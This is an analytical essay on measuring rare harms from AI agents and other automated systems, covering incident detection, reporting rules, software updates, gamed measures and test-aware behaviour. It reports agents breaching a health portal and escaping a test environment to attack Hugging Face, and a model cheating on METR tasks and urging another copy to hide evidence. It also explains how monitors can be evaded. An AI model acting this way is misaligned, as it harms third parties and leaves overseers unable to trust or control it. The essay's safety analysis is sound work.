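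These figures are not rates for the products customers use. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the most the models could do. The task was hard, and in some runs a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe wrongly that it could not succeed within its scope. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet in this way. AISI doesn't yet know how far the agents believed the situation was fictional, which may have affected their behaviour.

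For tasks of this kind, a rough rate for a deployed product would be

share of sessions with such a task × rate without safeguards × share that the safeguards fail to stop

Suppose that one session in 10,000 involves such a task and the safeguards fail one time in ten. The result is

0.0001 × 0.082 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0000008

or about one session in 1.2 million. The first and last numbers are invented, and changing either of them tenfold changes the answer tenfold. Moving from one end of AISI's interval to the other changes it only about threefold. More runs of the same test would therefore do little to improve the estimate, whereas measuring the safeguards and the mix of real tasks would help a lot.

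The test is still good evidence that such behaviour is possible. General security monitoring flagged the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began. Because the records were complete, AISI could then review every run with automated scanning and expert analysis, so the count of 10 is probably close to complete, which is rarely true of incident counts from ordinary use.

### Incidents that nobody has found

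An OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health statistics portal on 19 June 2026, but OpenAI did not notify the agency responsible until 10 September, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that an OpenAI executive later agreed the breach might not have become known without OpenAI's email.

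On average,

observed incidents = true incidents × probability of detection

If one operator detects 60% of its incidents and records 12, it probably had about 20. If another detects 10% and records 6, it probably had about 60, three times as many as the first, even though it recorded half as many. Waymo makes a similar correction for human crashes that nobody reports to the police.

The probability of detection also changes over time. Information Age reports that OpenAI has been using its models to review about 50 petabytes of data for incidents and has informed more than 100 organisations. A search that large can sharply increase the number of known incidents even if agents are behaving no worse than before. Recent months can look safer than they were because staff and outsiders have had less time to find what went wrong.

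Imperfect detection weakens the rule of three as well. If an operator sees no incident in n independent sessions and would detect each one with probability d, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about

3 / (n × d)

For 10,000 sessions with perfect detection, the bound is 0.03%. If the operator would notice only one incident in five, the bound rises to 0.15%, the same as for 2,000 sessions with perfect detection.

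### Estimating the incidents that are missing

An operator with two independent ways of finding incidents can estimate the total number of incidents by capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and then count how many marked fish appear in a second catch.

Suppose that an audit of the logs finds 30 incidents and customer complaints reveal 20 from the same period, with 6 in both. The complaints include 6 of the audit's 30 incidents, or 20%. If complaints reveal 20% of all incidents, then the 20 they revealed imply a total of

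30 × 20 / 6 = 100

The audit and the complaints together found 44 different incidents (30 + 20 − 6), so about 56 of the estimated 100 remain unknown. By the same reasoning, the audit detects about 30% of incidents. The estimated total is imprecise because it depends on an overlap of only 6 incidents. Correcting for small samples gives a total of 92, with a rough 95% interval from 46 to 138.

The method assumes that the two sources are independent, meaning that an incident found by the audit is no more or less likely than any other to cause a complaint. This is often false, because obvious incidents are easier for both auditors and customers to notice. Suppose there are really 200 incidents, of which 40 are obvious and 160 subtle. The audit finds 20 obvious and 10 subtle ones, while complaints reveal 11 obvious and 9 subtle ones. If the two sources are independent within each type, the expected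 overlap is

20 × 11/40 + 10 × 9/160 ≈ 6

The operator would see the same 30, 20 and 6 and again estimate 100, half the true number. Estimating each type separately would fix this if staff could sort the incidents reliably.

The estimate can also be too high. If auditors contact affected customers and put things right, those customers may not complain, so the overlap shrinks. Poor record-matching has the same effect. If staff fail to recognise 3 of the 6 shared incidents as the same events, the estimate doubles to 200. Privacy protections like Anthropic's can make matching harder, because linking a complaint to a log requires identifying the session.

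Some incidents cannot appear in either source. The restaurant with the false review may never learn that an agent wrote it, and an auditor may see nothing wrong with the message. Capture-recapture can't estimate how many such cases there are. Independent researchers who search public websites could find some of them. According to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, AI companies disclosed some breaches only after such researchers found them.

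### What reporting rules require

California has required large AI developers to report critical incidents since January 2026, according to Tam's *United States*. New York's RAISE Act, another law on frontier AI, takes effect in January 2027. Federal bills that would require incident reports have not passed. California's reporting threshold can exclude important cases. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California officials said the incident did not meet the threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

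The European Union's AI Act also requires developers to report some incidents, and OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the attack. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the law covered this incident but may not cover future ones. GovAI notes that the EU does not require an independent investigation either.

In October 2026, a White House task force told AI developers that they had a duty to report incidents. The announcement did not specify how the government would check compliance or punish companies that failed to report (UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*). The task force was still working on national reporting standards in mid-November. Australia's government has announced that it will legislate for rapid mandatory notification, but the announcement did not give a start date or define which companies must comply (Piper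 Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026)).

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes voluntary guidance from three American agencies. Under this guidance, a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight its operator put in place, even if nobody outside the company is affected. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable risk of such an incident, and could serve as a leading indicator, as with driverless cars.

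A duty to report incidents quickly doesn't speed up their detection. Hoefer describes a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police learned of the incident in early October. Better monitoring could have saved about two months, whereas immediate reporting would have saved only days.

Penalties can even reduce detection, because a company that doesn't look for incidents has nothing to report. In November, officials on the White House task force recommended that agencies limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months to encourage reporting (Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*). This could produce more candid reports, but limiting liability gives companies less reason to prevent harm. Requiring companies to keep logs and allow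 outside audits would address detection more directly.

Many agents also fall outside rules written for the largest developers. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that the spread of agents and openly available models makes independent reporting urgent. If a small company builds an agent on a model it runs itself, the model's developer has no logs of what the agent does.

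GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. These are good proposals, but its seven recommendations don't include reporting exposure (how much the systems are used), so regulators couldn't turn the incident and near-miss counts into rates.

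## New versions, gamed measures and behaviour under test

A complete and accurate record of what a system did last year can still be a poor guide to what it will do next year. The developer may have replaced the software, or trained it to raise the number that the trial measured. The system may also behave differently when it detects that it is in a trial.

### Clean cases spread over several versions

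Suppose a refill program acts alone on 1,000 requests and harms nobody. By the rule of three, the upper bound on its harm rate is 0.3%. But if the company updated the program after every 200 requests, each of the five versions handled only 200 requests, so the bound for each is 1.5%.

The 0.3% harm rate is still the average across the five versions, but new patients get only the latest one. Four harmless versions followed by one that harms 1.5% of patients would also average 0.3%.

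Researchers can avoid the problem by keeping the version fixed during a trial. Postponing updates is not enough, because a company that uses another developer's model over the internet may not notice when the developer changes it. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) requires AI systems that analyse studies and learn from each one to keep their memory frozen while a version is in force. An operator who validates a version in full must also use a fixed snapshot of the underlying model.

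Some researchers let the model version change during a trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) measured how much language models help novices with biology tasks. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through the study, and the researchers gave participants access to keep conditions realistic. Only 11% used it, and they found no significant effect on the results, though with so few users they could probably have detected only a large one.

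Freezing the version also has a drawback. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) points out that a trial's result can remain valid for the version studied while becoming less and less informative about the version in use. It also argues that not every update creates a new intervention. A tutoring program's model and interface may change quickly, but functions such as practice questions and feedback change more slowly, and the teaching aim changes more slowly still.

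That is a sensible way to carry over evidence about average benefits, but it is riskier for rare harms, which often come from implementation details. The software error in the Control-IQ trial could stop insulin for several hours, although the device's purpose and main functions had not changed.

### What pooling assumes

Treating all 1,000 refills as evidence about the latest version assumes that it is no worse than the earlier ones. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao and colleagues (2020) calculated how much the conclusion depends on that assumption. In their example, engineers are 90% confident before any road testing that a driverless car is 100 times safer than human drivers. With that prior belief, 69 million miles without a death are enough to make them 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. The company then updates the software.

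| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

A 1% doubt about the update makes safety much harder to show because the calculation uses the worst case that fits the engineers' beliefs. With 99% confidence in the update, that worst case has an 89% chance that both versions meet the engineers' target, a 10% chance that both are only about as safe as human drivers, and a 1% chance that the old version was nearly perfect and the update made it as dangerous as a human driver.

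The old miles are evidence against the 10% possibility, but they can't reduce the 1%, because a nearly perfect old version would have had a clean record anyway. Only the new miles count against it. After 69 million old miles and 19 million new ones, the engineers' confidence is

0.89 × 0.99 / (0.89 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.38 + 0.01 × 0.81) ≈ 95%

The 0.99, 0.38 and 0.81 are the chances of a clean record under each possibility.

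If the engineers are 80% confident that an update is no worse than the original, the new version needs more test miles than the original did. This is because they started with 90% confidence that the original met a very demanding target, and their belief about its replacement is weaker. An 80% chance is therefore a poor basis for pooling data from the two versions.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply similar mathematics to a car that moves from winter to summer driving with the same software. If an assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure count as about 120 summer ones. That ratio depends on their assumptions, so it wouldn't apply to a refill program, and they leave software updates to future work. But counting part of the old evidence is more reasonable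 than the usual practice of counting all of it or none.

A history of improvement doesn't justify pooling either. Zhao and colleagues note that a system can improve over the years even though some updates make it worse. A forecast based on the trend would not reflect a bad update until the system next failed.

For a system that makes one decision per case, there is a cheaper check. The company can run the new version on stored requests and count the decisions that change. Where both versions decide the same way, the patient's outcome would be the same too, so

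new harm rate ≤ old harm rate + share of decisions that change

If the new version changes 10 decisions in 1,000, its harm rate is at most about 0.3% + 1% = 1.3%, even if all ten changes are harmful. Doctors can also read those ten cases. The check works only if future requests resemble the stored ones. It is much weaker for an agent that takes hundreds of steps, because one different step can alter everything that follows.

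None of this is possible unless the records show which version made each decision. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) also recommend detailed records. They found that assessors who use coarse data can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be cautious. For example, a log might list four failures of a car's safety monitor without showing whether the monitor braked needlessly or missed a hazard each time.

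### Change plans and restarts

Reviewing every update to medical software from scratch would discourage improvements. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore allows a manufacturer to include a change plan in its application. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

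In slides explaining the guidance, the FDA gives the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers with the help of a drug. The manufacturer retrains the software and makes it 20% faster without loss of accuracy. The plan allowed for this, so the manufacturer doesn't need a new application. It would need one before releasing a version for a different dosing schedule, because the plan didn't mention one. The manufacturer also has to set the pass marks before testing an update, so it can't lower them after a disappointing result.

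Change plans are optional and still uncommon. Of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, 28 had one, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*.

Fibresolve, a program that helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease from chest scans, has already been updated under such a plan. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, tested both versions on the same 300 patients. The team included staff from the manufacturer. Version 2, which also uses age, sex and lung capacity, identified 37 of the 83 patients with the disease, while version 1 identified 34. The two versions disagreed about 10 of the 300 patients, and version 2 was right about 8 of them (calculated by subtraction).

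The plan set a non-inferiority margin of 10 percentage points, which is wide for a program that detects only 41% of cases. Version 2 would have met a much stricter margin, though, because the 95% interval for the change in sensitivity ran from −1.2 to +9.1 points. The test covered only diagnoses, so it doesn't show whether the update improved treatment or survival.

Comparing each update with the original version prevents a slow decline. If every version only had to be nearly as good as the one before, five updates that each lost 2 points could lose 10 in total. Fibresolve's plan also required version 2 to reach the original targets for sensitivity and specificity.

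The main weakness of these plans is that they cover only foreseeable changes. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, an analysis of a European proposal to introduce them, notes that developers of innovative AI often can't predict what they will need to change. The EU's AI Act already exempts changes defined in advance from a new assessment, but it doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*. The difficulty is worse for agents built on language models, because replacing the model can change behaviour that nobody thought to list.

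A trial should restart when an update changes what the system may do, whom it serves or the model that makes its decisions, unless a check on stored cases shows that very few decisions change. Correcting a spelling mistake in a message to patients doesn't justify a restart. METR used a similar test for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It extended an earlier finding of low risk for GPT-5 to the newer model because it saw no risk-critical changes to the model's affordances (roughly, what it can do), architecture or training incentives. This was an expert judgment rather than a calculation, and its reliability depends on how well the evaluators knew what the developer had changed.

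The operator can restart a trial without withdrawing the system by giving the new version to a small random share of cases and leaving the rest with the old one. This limits early harm and allows a direct comparison of the two versions, which a trial with a single frozen version can't provide.

### When the measure becomes the target

Testing both versions of Fibresolve on the same 300 patients made the comparison precise. But each time a developer reuses the same patients, it becomes easier to pick a version that happens to do well on them. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a program on 100 cases, and each version has a true accuracy of 80%. The standard error of each score is 4 percentage points, so the best of the 20 will score about 87% on average, though its accuracy in use will still be 80%.

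Rerunning a single version has a similar effect if its answers vary. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* allows one binding run per study, because repeating a run until it gives the desired result changes the error rate.

Testing on fresh cases can expose this kind of luck, but it doesn't help when training has taught the system to improve its score without improving the outcome the score is meant to track. Suppose a company trains a refill program to reduce complaints. The program could do this by approving every request, since patients who get what they ask for rarely complain. Complaints would be just as low among new patients, even though more of them would be taking drugs they should have stopped.

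People can distort a measure in the same way. California publishes how often safety drivers take over from self-driving test cars, and Zhao and colleagues warn against treating a falling rate as evidence of safety. Doing so gives companies a reason to reduce takeovers instead of making the cars safer. Takeovers, like users' interruptions of coding agents, can also become rarer simply because people trust the system more.

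The clearest recent example is METR's (2026) estimate of the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the model attempted more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

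METR found more cheating in the model than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. It defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate depends on how METR scores runs that involve cheating.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
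|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Results from the same runs of the same model differ by a factor of more than 20, depending on how cheating is counted. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which measures what the model achieved within the rules. This may understate its ability, because it might have solved some of the tasks honestly if cheating had been impossible. Discarding the runs that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, although it seems fairer. Counting those runs as successes measures how well the model can obtain a passing mark by any means. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measure of the model's abilities.

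An outcome score therefore needs a rule about which methods are allowed, and researchers have to set it before they see the results. Otherwise a developer could report 270 hours in its advertising and 11.3 hours in its safety report. Even with a fixed rule, cheating that nobody notices still counts as success. METR adds that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

### Judging the end state or the process

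The insulin trials provide a good argument for judging a system only by what it achieves, though some would also judge how it works. A closed loop makes hundreds of dosing decisions a day, and a doctor who had to approve or criticise each one would learn little beyond what the patient's glucose readings already show. Rules about process also tend to protect current practice, so they would penalise a system that found a better method. And a developer can train a system to satisfy a process rule as easily as an outcome measure. For example, a refill program could ask every question on its checklist and ignore the answers.

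The case for judging the process is that good results can depend on conditions that won't recur. A coding agent that passes a test by finding a stored answer will be no use to a customer whose problem has none. An agent that passes by getting around a security control may do the same later where it causes damage. A reviewer who examines the process can see either fault in a single run, but one who looks only at outcomes has to wait for the damage. A shop's accounts don't show whether its profit was earned honestly or by breaking rules, however long the trial lasts.

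Much of this disagreement disappears if the process rules are prohibitions rather than instructions. A short list of forbidden methods, such as deceiving customers or reading hidden answers, leaves a system free to find better ones. METR's usual scoring works this way. But a system may still find a harmful method that nobody thought to forbid.

How much a trial needs to review a system's methods depends on what the system is allowed to do. An insulin controller's limits already rule out most bad methods, so a trial can judge it almost entirely by the outcome. An agent with a web browser and a bank account can reach an outcome in far more ways, so its trial also needs some review of how it got there.

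### Good behaviour that depends on the trial

A product can behave differently under test without having intentions. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Repeating the laboratory test would not have exposed this, but researchers had noticed the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road.

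Suppose there is a 1% chance that an AI system is test-sensitive, meaning here that it behaves well whenever it detects a trial and sometimes causes harm otherwise. Suppose also that it always detects the trial, and that any other system would be harmless. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is test-sensitive after a clean trial:

0.01 × 1 / (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 1) = 1%

Both kinds of system were certain to pass, so passing leaves the probability at 1%, even in a trial of a million cases. Mukundan and colleagues state the general principle that more observations of the same kind can't decide between two explanations that agree on everything observable.

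A clean trial can even make test-sensitivity slightly more likely. If an ordinary system harms one patient in 1,000, it gets through 250 cases without harm only 78% of the time, whereas the test-sensitive one always does. The probability then rises from 1% to

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.78) ≈ 1.3%

Unannounced observation in ordinary use is different because the two kinds of system should produce different results. Suppose the test-sensitive system misbehaves in 2% of ordinary cases, and reviewers examine 200 of them that the system couldn't distinguish from the rest. It would have a clean record only 1.8% of the time (0.98²⁰⁰). If reviewers find nothing wrong, the probability falls to

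0.01 × 0.018 / (0.01 × 0.018 + 0.99) ≈ 0.02%

or about one in 5,600. A single violation would also be informative. If ordinary systems commit such a violation in one case in 10,000, finding one in a randomly chosen case would raise the probability from 1% to 67%.

These numbers depend on how often the system misbehaves. If it misbehaved in only one ordinary case in 100,000, reviewing 200 cases would leave the probability almost unchanged. Unannounced checks therefore provide good evidence against frequent misbehaviour, but very little against a system that waits for a rare opportunity.

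The easiest way to observe a system without warning it is to check a random sample of finished cases, because the system cannot tell which cases will be sampled while it is working on them. Utah's third phase, in which doctors read 5% to 10% of renewals, could serve this purpose. A system might infer that any case could be checked and behave well for that reason. That would keep patients safe, but only while the checks continued.

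Many outcome-based trials take place in ordinary use, which limits the risk that a system will recognise a test and behave differently. A Waymo car carrying a passenger in Phoenix has no separate test to detect, and an insulin controller receives too few kinds of information to recognise one. The risk is greatest for general-purpose models in staged tests, where invented names, unusually convenient tools or an explicit instruction could reveal the test. Researchers can reduce this risk by giving the system the same instructions and inputs in the trial as in use.

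Current models show some ability to recognise tests. METR observed substantial situational awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the evaluation environment. The model still cheated often and fairly openly, so this finding doesn't show that recognising a test made it behave better. The UK AI Security Institute's 122 live-internet runs don't settle the effect of recognition either. There is therefore better evidence that models recognise tests than that recognition changes their behaviour, but researchers can't safely assume it has no effect.

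METR finds it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI detected and reported the model's misbehaviour, because the same monitoring would probably reveal more dangerous tendencies too. The reported incidents include attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. If a future model showed far less misbehaviour, METR might become more concerned, since the model could have learned to avoid detection.

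This reasoning is sound, but it could make every result look alarming without a way to tell a better model from one that hides its faults. Planted errors, which can test users' attention, could also test the monitors. If the monitors caught as many planted errors as before but found fewer real faults, the model would be more likely to have improved than to be hiding its faults.

### What can supplement outcomes

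Reviewers can read a model's actions and its written reasoning, which many models produce before they answer, and may find a plan to cheat even when the result looks normal. METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's unedited reasoning for its evaluation. But a model may leave its real reasons out of its written reasoning, and developers can make this worse by penalising bad thoughts during training, which rewards the model for hiding them. METR credits OpenAI with avoiding that practice.

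Outside reviewers also depend on the developer for access. METR argues that ordinary tests before release cannot establish whether a model has merely become better at evading monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to the company's internal systems. Its report needed OpenAI's approval. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked some of them.

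Researchers can also examine the numbers inside a model while it works and look for patterns that accompany deception or the recognition of a test. Such a detector could be useful even if it were unreliable, because it doesn't rely on the system's behaviour. Suppose it flags 90% of test-sensitive systems and 5% of others. With a prior of 1%, a flag raises the probability to

0.01 × 0.90 / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 15%

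and the absence of a flag lowers it to about 0.1%. A million clean trial cases couldn't do that if the system always recognised the trial. The difficulty is knowing the 90% and the 5%. To measure them, researchers need models that they know to be test-sensitive, and models they have deliberately trained that way may differ inside from one that became so by accident.

Limits on damage work even when no one knows how the system works inside. A shop agent that can refund no more than $2,000 a day can lose at most $60,000 through refunds if staff take 30 days to notice a fault. The limit has to cover total refunds, since a cap of $50 on each refund would still allow $500,000 in losses over 10,000 refunds.

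Limits also block some useful actions, as they did for the two children whose bionic pancreases were already giving their maximum dose. They protect poorly against serious harm that a single action can cause, such as a wrong prescription that kills someone. And they work only if the system can't get around them, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke out of a test environment in July 2026.
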